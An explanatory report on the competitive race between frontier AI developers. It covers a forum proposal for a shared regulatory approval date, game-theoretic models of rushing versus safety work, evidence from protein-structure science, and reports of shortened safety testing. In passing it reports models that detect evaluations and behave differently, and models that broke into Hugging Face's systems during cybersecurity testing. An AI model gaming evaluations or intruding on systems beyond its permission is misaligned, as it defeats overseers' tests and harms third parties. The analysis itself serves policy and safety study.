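# Racing between AI developers, and whether a shared deadline removes the incentive to rush

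## The race between AI developers and the proposal for a shared deadline

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Only a handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They are in a race because each stands to gain customers and revenue by releasing before the others. A developer in a race can save time by skipping or shortening safety work that it would have done without competitors. One proposed remedy is a shared deadline, under which a regulator treats all models submitted by a set date as simultaneous and decides on them together, so a company cannot start selling sooner by finishing early.

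### How developers build and test a frontier model

Developers start building a frontier model with pretraining, in which the model acquires its basic abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Regulators usually measure its size by compute, a term that covers both the hardware and the amount of calculation used in training, as LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains. A common unit for the calculation is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. More compute, together with more data and more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), has generally produced more capable models. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular tasks and shape how it behaves. Improvements increasingly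 come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment.

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Evaluators ask, for example, whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its testers. By then, the developer may already be using the model inside the company to write code or do research, which is known as internal use. The last step is selling the model to customers, and monitoring continues afterwards.

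Developers do safety work at all of these stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), they increasingly use defence in depth, in which they layer safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. Safety work includes alignment, the effort to make a system behave in accordance with human values and intent, and security, which keeps outsiders from stealing the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, adds the ability to look inside a model and see what it is doing, and the willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong.

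Much of this work cannot start until there is a model to work on. If evaluators find a fault, the developer has to fix it and the evaluators have to test again, because the fix may have changed something else. Testing has also become harder. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a clean result on a quick test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

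WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. According to UA.News, the company moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, with more than 100 further transfers under way, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These staff would otherwise have been improving the next model's abilities in areas customers pay for.

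### The fear of slowing down alone

Each developer would prefer a slower race but fears slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Two months later, the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Any of them could in theory have slowed down at any time, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, cite competition at home and abroad and the profit motive as obstacles. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that spends six extra weeks on safety while its rivals carry on may lose much of its lead while barely slowing the frontier. If all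 of them spend the six weeks, their relative positions change little. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* recommends that a company set itself a speed limit, but makes an exception if complying would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A company may not know how cautious its competitors are, however. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

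### The rolling-thresholds proposal

On 12 January 2025 a writer using the name Larks posted a plan for getting around this problem on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good by careful reasoning. The title is *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. It is a forum proposal of a few pages, not a law and not an industry plan. It is nevertheless unusually specific, because it gives the shared deadline actual dates:

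- Before training starts, every company that intends to train a cutting-edge model registers a plan with the regulator. The plan says how the company expects the model to behave and on what criteria it would halt the training run if something unexpected happened.
- On 1 January the regulator raises the cap on the size of a training run, measured for instance in floating-point operations or parameters. The registered runs may then begin, up to the new size.
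- 30 June is the cut-off date, the last day on which a submission counts as part of the group. The regulator treats all models that arrive by then as if they had arrived at the same moment. Later models fall under a first-come rule: the regulator evaluates and approves them in order of arrival.
- From July the regulator evaluates the group, using tests that it keeps updating and may keep partly secret.
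- 31 December is the approval date. Models that behaved as expected, and showed no evidence of misalignment, deception or unsafe behaviour, may go on sale from that day.
- Over the following year alignment researchers have access to the approved models, on which they try out theories and develop new tests.

If no models of the new size pass, the regulator postpones the next increase until some do. Anyone may train models of sizes two to three generations back without oversight. Approved models face relatively few restrictions on use. Larks compares this with American medicine, where doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it for one.

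The main claim is that, when everything submitted by 30 June is evaluated and approved together, there is "no incentive to race faster than this". If one company finishes its model on 31 January and another finishes on 29 June, both start selling on 31 December. Finishing five months earlier does not bring the first company's release forward, and it could have spent those months on safety work without delaying the release. Under a first-come rule, the same five months might have put it on the market well ahead of its rival. The reasoning applies to the date of sale, and to companies confident of meeting the cut-off date.

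The models should all move together because of the cap, though in principle each could have its own fixed interval for training and testing. Larks does not want anyone to train at a new size until researchers have had time to study the previous one and build tests from it. Companies will want to start as soon as the cap rises, so their runs will bunch together anyway. Larks hopes that the regulator's staff can alternate between designing tests and applying them. On a yearly cycle, they would design tests in the first half of the year, while the companies train, and apply them in the second. But a yearly cycle would also let training at the next size begin the day after approval, so researchers would do most of their studying during the next round of training rather than before it, as the plan intends. A slower cycle would remove the overlap at some commercial cost. Larks leaves the pace open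 as a trade-off between safety on one side and usefulness and compliance on the other.

Some features of the plan are meant to turn competition towards safety. During the evaluation, outside parties would get limited access to the models and could try to demonstrate unsafe behaviour in them. A company that had found and fixed a fault in its own model would have good reason to look for it in a competitor's. It would also have reason to exaggerate what it found, so the regulator would need to check its claims. The registered plans would also favour a company that understands its own methods, because it can predict more accurately how its model will turn out and is less likely to depart from its plan than a company that works by trial and error.

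The plan relies on access to the American market to enforce the deadline. Larks argues that frontier training is so expensive that developers would be foolish to train a model they could not sell in the United States, much as drug companies abandon products the FDA would reject even if their home regulator would accept them. Export controls on advanced chips could put pressure on countries that did not comply. Because the regulator would have considerable power, Larks suggests barring it from judging models' political leanings, holding it to the schedule, and requiring its staff to sell relevant investments and wait before taking jobs in the industry.

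### What the plan assumes

Larks lists a dozen premises and notes that the plan does not depend on all of them. Some concern values or politics, such as the claims that an indefinite stop to AI development is unacceptable and that China does not want to spend heavily on speculative leaps if the United States refrains. Much of the argument depends on three technical premises.

The first assumption is that increased compute drives a lot of progress and that a regulator can measure it fairly objectively. Heim and Koessler (2024) support this in *Training Compute Thresholds*, arguing that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve regulatory scrutiny, since it correlates with both capabilities and risks. But added compute now improves results after training too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a shift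 towards inference-time reasoning, in which a finished model does more calculation while it works on an answer, and warns that this undermines rules based on the scale of pretraining. LawAI argues that a threshold is necessary but that any threshold will become obsolete, so the definition should be easy to update. The January revision of the rolling cap would therefore need to update which compute counts as well as how much is allowed, because a cap that counted only pretraining would leave companies free to race in everything that comes afterwards.

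The second premise is that progress is gradual. The third, which depends on it, is that tests designed with one generation of models should remain valid for the next. The whole sequence of study, cap and evaluation depends on this. If abilities arrived in a jump, the regulator would spend July to December looking for the wrong things. Even without a jump, models that recognise when they are being tested are a problem for the third premise, because they might keep passing an older test after it had stopped measuring anything. This would not restore the incentive to finish early, since the approval date would still be the same for everyone, but the regulator might be unable to tell whether a company had used the extra months for safety work.

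### Problems that the author concedes

Larks acknowledges several gaps in the plan, beginning with inference scaling and other improvements made after training. A model could pass in December and become more capable the following spring because its developer had found a better way of running it. Larks leaves open whether approval should cover how a model is used as well as the model itself. The basic plan also does not directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training or address risks from models that use far less compute than frontier models. By limiting size, it may also encourage companies to look for major advances in algorithms, the methods by which models learn, which could produce the sudden jumps that the plan assumes will not happen. Larks mentions variants that would cover training and smaller models, though covering smaller models would demand much more of the regulator.

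Readers on LessWrong, a related forum where the post also appeared, pointed out that the plan does not directly regulate algorithms. Larks agreed, explaining that a government can probably control total compute and run tests agreed beforehand, but that he would not trust it to recognise a new algorithmic advance that needed evaluation. Larks added that algorithms have no single measure comparable to the size of a training run, and accepted that the plan barely covers their theft or leakage.

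Another reader expected the regulator to impose an unlimited pause in practice as models approached superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), because any such model would be at least somewhat dangerous. The post contains a partial answer. Model sizes stop being regulated after two generations, so the worst that can happen to a company is delay. This holds if one company's model fails while others pass. But if every model fails, the next size increase does not happen and no new generation begins, so the current size stays regulated and the delay has no end date. Whether that is a defect depends on why the models failed, and someone who thinks the tests are sound may well believe the plan is working properly.

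Larks agreed with a commenter that finding the political will to enact such a scheme "seems like a big issue", and presented the post as a concrete example for people who did not know what to ask for. Governments and companies have since begun to set dates for AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the milestones that the White House and six companies agreed in December 2026 concern auditors, board reviews and internal controls, not when anyone may release a model.

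## Why being first pays and what that does to safety work

A shared deadline is aimed at the gain a company gets from selling before its rivals do. Economists have built several models of how that gain affects the time and money developers give to safety, and their conclusions differ on some important points, including whether more competitors make matters worse. The most precise measurements of how racing affects careful work come from the study of protein structures.

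### Sources of first-mover advantage

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain in customers, data or money from releasing before rivals. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) trace this advantage in AI to several sources, the first of which is user data. Users correct a model's answers, rephrase their requests and show what they prefer. The developer can use this data to improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The data is especially useful for rare requests that a developer would struggle to anticipate, and it may become more valuable if good public training text runs short. But the effect could be weak if rivals can get similar data or if additional data soon stops improving the model much.

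Switching costs also favour the company that arrives first. A business that has built one developer's model into its software has to rebuild and retest that software to switch to another. Someone whose AI assistant has learned their habits and preferences would have to start again with a new one.

Choi and colleagues also describe a feedback loop inside the companies, in which a company with a better model for internal use can make faster progress on its next one. This advantage begins when the model works, which may be months before anyone can buy it. User data and switching costs build up mainly after release, so a common approval date would start them at the same time for every company that passed, but it would not delay the gain from internal use.

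Each generation of frontier models costs more to build, which adds to the pressure to be first. A market of a given size can then support fewer developers, and a company that falls behind may not get another chance. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says early companies also have better access to talent and can set standards that later ones must follow.

### Releasing now or testing first

Choi and colleagues represent all these advantages with a single number, the market share that an early firm keeps after its rival arrives. Their model has two identical firms and two periods. In the first period, each firm either deploys its AI model or holds it back for testing. A firm that waits can deploy in the second period.

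Neither firm knows at the start whether its model is safe. The probability that it is unsafe is λ. A safe model earns a profit of 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe in the period when the firm deploys it, and the firm pays L in liability. The firm can then withdraw the model and prevent further harm. The expected profit from deploying an untested model for one period is therefore:

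Eₛ = (1 − λ) − λL

Competition matters most when Eₛ is negative, which means that deploying without a test loses money on average. If the test is perfect, a firm without competitors would always test first, because it would learn everything it needed to know without risking the liability.

With two firms, a head start may be worth the risk. If both deploy in the same period, they share the market equally. If one deploys early and its model proves safe, it keeps a share k, which is more than half, when the other arrives. The early firm benefits from this only if both models are safe, since an unsafe rival would not enter at all. The probability that both are safe is μ = (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), where ρ measures how closely the two models' risks are related, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The gain from pre-emptive entry is:

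Eₚ = δμ(k − ½)

Here δ is the weight firms give to the second period relative to the first. The table shows what a firm can expect in each case, where ν = λ(1 − λ)(1 − ρ) is the probability that its own model is safe and its rival's is not.

| | Rival deploys now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm deploys now** | ½Eₛ + δ(½μ + ν) | Eₛ + δ(kμ + ν) |
| **Firm tests first** | δ((1 − k)μ + ν) | δ(½μ + ν) |

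Deploying immediately changes a firm's expected payoff by Eₛ + Eₚ if its rival tests first, and by ½Eₛ + Eₚ if its rival also deploys immediately. The expected loss, Eₛ, is halved in the second case because the firms share the market and therefore the liability. A firm therefore has a stronger reason to deploy early when it expects its rival to do the same.

The outcome depends on how the gain from pre-emption, Eₚ, compares with the size of the expected loss, |Eₛ|. If Eₚ is larger than |Eₛ|, each firm deploys immediately whatever the other does. If Eₚ is smaller than half of |Eₛ|, both firms test. In between, both testing and both deploying are equilibria, meaning that neither firm would want to switch on its own. Choi and colleagues call the second outcome a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off if both tested, but neither wants to be the only one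 that waited.

Some illustrative numbers, which do not come from the paper, make the difference clearer. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, the liability is 5, ρ is one half, and firms weigh both periods equally, the expected loss from deploying untested is 0.2 and the probability that both models are safe is 72 per cent. Each firm can expect 0.44 if both test and 0.34 if both deploy immediately.

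- With k at 60 per cent, the gain from pre-emption is 0.072. Both firms test.
- With k at 70 per cent, it is 0.144. A firm that expects its rival to test gets 0.44 by testing and 0.384 by deploying, so it tests. If it expects its rival to deploy, it gets 0.34 by deploying and 0.296 by testing, so it deploys.
- With k at 80 per cent, it is 0.216. Both firms deploy, although they would each earn more if both tested.

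Risk and liability are the same in all three cases. Only the reward for being early has changed.

Developers are also more likely to race when their models are similar. The firm that moves first gains most from its head start when its rival's model turns out to be safe too, and this happens more often if the two models have the same strengths and faults. Choi and colleagues consider this a realistic concern because frontier developers use broadly similar methods.

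Liability alone does not stop firms from releasing too early. Choi and colleagues show that a single firm would choose the socially best release date if its liability equalled D/(1 + C), where D is the total harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers per unit of the firm's profit. Competing firms could still release too early under this rule, because each would be trying to take market share from the other. They also recommend reducing first-mover advantages, but doubt that governments have many ways to do so. A common approval date would be one way to reduce those advantages.

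The model leaves out much of what makes frontier safety difficult. It assumes that a firm that waits will also test its product, whereas a real company could use the extra months to add features. It also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further damage, which a real company could not do if its AI system had been stolen or had escaped its control.

### When each firm waits for the other

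Competition can also make firms too slow, at least from their own point of view, when tests are imperfect and a rival's experience is informative. Choi and colleagues assume that a test detects an unsafe model with probability β and never raises a false alarm. Deployment then reveals faults that the test would miss. If the two firms' models carry exactly the same risk, each firm can also learn from the other's release whether its own model is safe. Each would therefore like its rival to go first and bear the liability if something goes wrong.

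Suppose the chance of an unsafe model is 25 per cent, liability is 5, tests catch three quarters of unsafe models, an early firm would keep 70 per cent of the market, and both periods have equal weight. These numbers are again only an illustration. If both firms deploy immediately, each has an expected payoff of 0.125. If both wait, each can expect about 0.10. If only one deploys immediately, it can expect 0.025, while the firm that waits can expect 0.225, because it enters only after seeing that its rival's model is safe. So both firms wait, even though each would expect more if both deployed immediately.

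For a given first-mover advantage, the danger of a race is greatest when the probability of an unsafe model is fairly low. As that probability rises, firms begin to hold back, hoping to learn from each other. When it is high enough, no firm deploys early, which is also what firms would choose if they acted together. Better testing does not always reduce racing. When a firm can learn more from its own tests than from a rival's release, it has less reason to wait and watch, and more reason to enter early if a rival does.

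Choi and colleagues call early deployment insufficient here because it falls short of what would maximise the firms' joint profits. But they find that if a catastrophe would do great harm to society, welfare is usually highest when neither firm deploys in the first period. If a shared deadline puts every model on sale on the same day, though, no company can see how customers use a rival's model before releasing its own, so the regulator's tests have to find more of the faults.

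### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Besides choosing a release date, a company has to decide how much of its staff and computing power to devote to safety while it builds the model. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety reduces the risk of "doom" (the paper's term) but delays AGI.

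One paper finds that dividing the same total resources among more firms increases the industry's total speed and the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. With more rivals to beat, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. It also finds that once the market exceeds a critical size, the expected value to firms of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but they continue to race.

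This sounds irrational, but a firm cannot avoid a catastrophe by dropping out. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they were in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. A simplified comparison, which is not the paper's own model, shows the reasoning. Let q be the probability of catastrophe, D the loss it would cause the firm, W the prize and p the firm's chance of winning. If q is the same whether or not the firm takes part:

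Expected value of racing = p(1 − q)W − qD

Expected value of dropping out = −qD

The possible loss from catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out. The firm races for any positive prize, even when qD is so large that it would prefer nobody to race. In reality, an additional competitor may raise q, and a firm that accounts for this has some reason to hold back, but it still bears only part of the harm its speed causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related problem between the United States and China, in which fear of coming second leads each side to undervalue waiting.

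The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the critical size. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe changes direction at the critical size. When there are fewer firms than that, extra resources may make development safer because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Limiting resources could then do harm, even if it slowed the race.

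In their model, if one firm credibly commits to more safety work and a slower pace, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The likely reason is that a slower competitor gives the others more time before someone wins, so they can move some resources from speed to safety. The commitment has to be credible because a firm that had only made a promise could speed up again once its rivals slowed down. This offers some hope to companies that fear slowing down alone, but the benefit depends on how strongly rivals respond.

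Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about that response. He models three companies during a period in which AI increasingly automates AI research. In his main example, they race through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. A common rule limiting the computing power each devotes to research would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the probability to 4.1 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. Their response depends on how the prize is divided and need not reinforce the first company's restraint.

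Gan separates two reasons for racing. A company that moves faster is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the extra danger it creates. If he removes the contest for the prize first, the difference in risk between racing and the common rule falls by more than 90 per cent when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, and by 69 per cent when it is 25 per cent. The order of removal matters because a company that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to any private gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in the high-risk case and 44 per cent in the low-risk case.

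These results support removing the reward for arriving first, but Gan's method assumes part of the answer. He assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to capability research, then adjusts the strength of the contest until that choice makes sense for them. At this speed, another month of delay would lower the total accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and the companies' failure to count the full danger would explain refusing such a delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075, so the contest has to account for the difference. The percentages therefore show how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, not how strong it is in the real industry. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are also judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario.

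### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Applied to AI, this means that each side races whether or not the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects this view, arguing that its supporters may overestimate the benefits of winning and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

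*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, makes a more exact objection. In its model, two sides each choose to build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. If only one builds and keeps control of its AI, it gains W and the other loses W. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning. The side that gets there first loses control with probability q, and then both lose D.

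A side that builds while the other pauses can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This is better than a mutual pause only if:

q < W/(W + D)

Below this threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will. If both sides think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent, winning is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −9. Then a mutual pause is worth 0 to each side, building alone is worth −1, building together is worth −1.8 and pausing while the other builds is worth −2.6. Both sides prefer the mutual pause, but each will build if it expects the other to build.

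The author argues that several heads of AI companies take the risk seriously enough for this to apply to them. Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the threshold, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make each side less willing to rely on the other. An agreement would still need ways to check compliance, even if neither side had a reason to cheat while the other complied.

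The threshold depends heavily on how much decision-makers value winning. One reader of the post pointed out that the leader of an AI company might expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. This would make W larger and raise the level of risk at which they preferred a mutual pause. The post assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. If a loser's AI could cause one too, pausing could be the better choice even when the other side builds.

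The argument is about whether to build at all, but companies usually face much smaller decisions. Cutting two weeks from a round of testing may raise the risk of catastrophe only slightly while giving a company a useful lead over a rival. A company could therefore prefer a mutual pause to an all-out race and still have reason to cut corners on one test after another.

The model by Choi and colleagues contains both games. In the numerical example above, firms face a prisoner's dilemma when the early firm keeps 80 per cent of the market and a stag hunt when it keeps 70 per cent. In the stag hunt, firms may need only reliable assurance that their rivals will test too. A firm in the prisoner's dilemma can still gain by deploying immediately even if it knows its rival will test, so a rule has to reduce that gain or penalise early deployment.

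The effect of adding competitors also depends on the model. One of the authors of the 2026 paper on AGI had earlier reached the opposite result. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, lets each developer choose how much freedom to give a dangerous technology. More freedom makes it stronger in competition, but may set off a catastrophe that harms everyone. Developer i's expected payoff is:

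Uᵢ = [1 − F(m)] × (xᵢᵅ / Σxⱼᵅ) × πᵢ − F(m)

Here xᵢ is the developer's own level of recklessness, m is the highest level that anyone chooses, and F(m) is the probability of catastrophe at that level. The fraction is the developer's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and α measures how much a stronger technology improves that chance. πᵢ is the value of winning, on a scale where catastrophe is a loss of 1.

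The probability of catastrophe depends only on how reckless the most reckless developer is. A more cautious developer can therefore loosen its restrictions to the same level and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger. In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of recklessness, and the one that values winning most determines how high that level can be.

The benefit of becoming slightly more reckless than everyone else is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers. This fraction is 0.25 with two developers, 0.22 with three and 0.19 with four, because a small improvement is less likely to change who wins when there are more competitors. When the prize is small compared with the loss from catastrophe, risk is highest with two developers. In the later paper, by contrast, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources towards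 speed. Gan also finds that adding companies raises total risk in the cases he calculates, although each company may do less research. A government would need to know which model best resembled the industry before using these models to choose the number of competitors.

There is closer agreement that a reward for being ahead encourages rushing. In Choi and colleagues' model, a larger market share for the early firm makes racing more likely. Polborn finds that a larger α makes every developer more reckless, even if all of them value winning much less than they fear catastrophe. Gan finds that companies slow down when they no longer compete for the prize. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team can likewise improve its chance of arriving first by taking fewer precautions.

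Competition need not reduce every kind of safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many safety improvements also improve the product, so strong competition should encourage considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. For example, a company that sells an unreliable coding assistant will lose customers. But the paper finds that companies neglect the longer-term research needed to understand and reduce catastrophic risks. A test for rare but disastrous behaviour may attract few customers even if it is very important.

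### What racing does to quality in science

Evidence on racing comes from laboratory games, such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), and from the field, where scientists compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These scientists can improve a structure by working on it longer, but they risk losing the credit if another team publishes first. Hill and Stein predicted that the most promising projects would attract the most competitors and that scientists would therefore rush them most.

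Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public repository of comparable, dated projects. It groups identical structures, so researchers can see when several teams were working on the same one. Hill and Stein measured a project's potential by predicting how many citations its structure would receive, using what scientists could know before they started, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.

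They measured quality separately, using technical scores of how well the structure fitted the experimental data. One was refinement resolution, the smallest distance between layers of a crystal that the experiment could detect, so a lower value means a more detailed structure. The separate measure matters because a badly executed study of an important protein may still receive many citations.

Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential projects were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race to publish, a relative increase of about 60 per cent. Scientists completed them more than two months faster, but the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, a substantial difference.

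The difficulty of studying important proteins does not seem to be the only reason their structures are of lower quality. Hill and Stein controlled for the complexity of the structures, and this barely changed their estimates. They also compared most scientists with structural-genomics groups, which are federally funded to deposit a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20 per cent of these groups' structures ever appear in journal articles, compared with more than 80 per cent of other scientists' structures. Difficulty alone should have affected both groups in the same way, but quality fell more sharply with potential among the scientists who had more reason to race.

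Hill and Stein found further support in a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields believed a project would face. Those who believed a project was very competitive expected to work faster and carry out fewer quality checks. This is close to what people fear in AI, though the researchers were answering questions about a project and had no commercial product to sell.

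Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by depositing better versions of the same structures. This usually required a completely new experiment, which typically cost about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion improving low-quality structures since the repository began in 1971. In science, therefore, rushing mainly meant that work had to be redone. An AI developer may be able to fix an ordinary fault in a later version, but that version cannot undo a catastrophe caused by an earlier one.

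The scientists who came second lost less than one might expect. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified 1,611 races in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before any competitor's version became public. Because the losing teams had already finished their work, later differences in outcomes mostly reflected the reward for being first. The losing teams' papers received 21 per cent fewer citations and were 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published at all. The losing paper received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations.

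Scientists greatly overestimate how much they lose by being scooped. The 915 structural biologists who answered a survey expected a scooped paper to receive 59 per cent fewer citations than the winning paper, which would give the winner about 71 per cent of the pair's citations. The measured share was 56 per cent. They also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 25 per cent, whereas Hill and Stein found that it was about 3 per cent. If AI companies also overestimate how much they would lose by coming second, they may cut corners for an advantage that is smaller than they believe. A shared deadline would then work only if it left little to gain from finishing early and the companies believed this.

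## What AI developers have done under competitive pressure

AI companies have no equivalent of the structural biologists' public repository. Outsiders learn how long a company tested a model, or which steps it skipped, from the company's own documents, employees who talk to journalists, and the testers it brings in. These sources can show that a company did less than it used to, or less than it had promised. Whether it would have done more without competitors is harder to establish, and in most known cases observers have inferred the role of competition from the circumstances. The main exception is Anthropic's 2026 change to its safety policy, because the company itself gave competition as a reason.

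AI developers have rushed releases since the first commercial chatbots. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and in early February 2023 Google and Microsoft announced their own chatbots within a day of each other. Google's promotional material for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced threats and declarations of love in response to early users, and within days Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The timing makes competition a likely cause of the rush. The faults were embarrassing but did little harm, because these models could do far less than those of 2026.

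### Less time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days (Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testing had also become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks that testers found (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Some testers had less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One of them called this reckless, and some researchers inside the company told the newspaper that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

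When a reporter asked OpenAI about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's policy for testing and containing severe risks, which it had updated four days after the story appeared. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a possible explanation for shorter tests. OpenAI could by then release better models more often because advances in reasoning let it add new abilities with less training, so it wanted automated tests that it could run on every release. It would use slower investigations, such as work with outside experts or experiments in a biology laboratory, to check from time to time that the automated tests were still reliable.

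Some of the fall in testing time from months to days may reflect smaller differences between successive models, since six months of testing on a slightly changed model would mostly repeat earlier work. This does not resolve the testers' complaint that the work had become less thorough, or explain why OpenAI was releasing models so often. The press accounts describe pressure from Google, Meta and xAI as the background, while OpenAI's own explanation concerns technology. The number of sources strongly supports the claim that testing became shorter, but the cause is less certain.

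Outside evaluators made similar complaints about the wider industry in July 2026. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now had far less time to study a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the company limited the number of requests through it, so they reached the cap before they could run a large test.

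Testing was also becoming more expensive. Larger tests use more computing power, and frontier models all score so highly on the older ones that those tests no longer distinguish between them. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price.

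Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, attributed the short testing periods and limited access to the evaluators' dependence on the companies. Developers let outsiders test unreleased models voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". This explanation differs from racing, since a company without competitors might also restrict access to save computing power or protect its secrets. But the two explanations are compatible, because an evaluator with no right to more time can do little when a company is in a hurry. Axios names several evaluators but not the companies that cut their time, and the reporter made the connection with the race to market. A rule that set aside several months for evaluation, as Larks's plan does, would help with the lack of time whatever its cause.

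The companies have since begun to offer closer access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors, outside organisations that work in a secure environment on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. This is a pilot that OpenAI chose to set up, so the dependence Chan described remains.

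Earlier access to models may matter as much as longer access. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued afterwards that release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable and misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, extra time between the end of training and release would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

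### Late and missing safety documents

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American developers promised governments that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks, documents that describe levels of risk and what the company will do when a model reaches each one. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher collects cases in which developers seem to have fallen short. The article draws on work by the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to the companies' policies and violations of them. Gallagher writes as a critic but includes the companies' responses to several of the charges.

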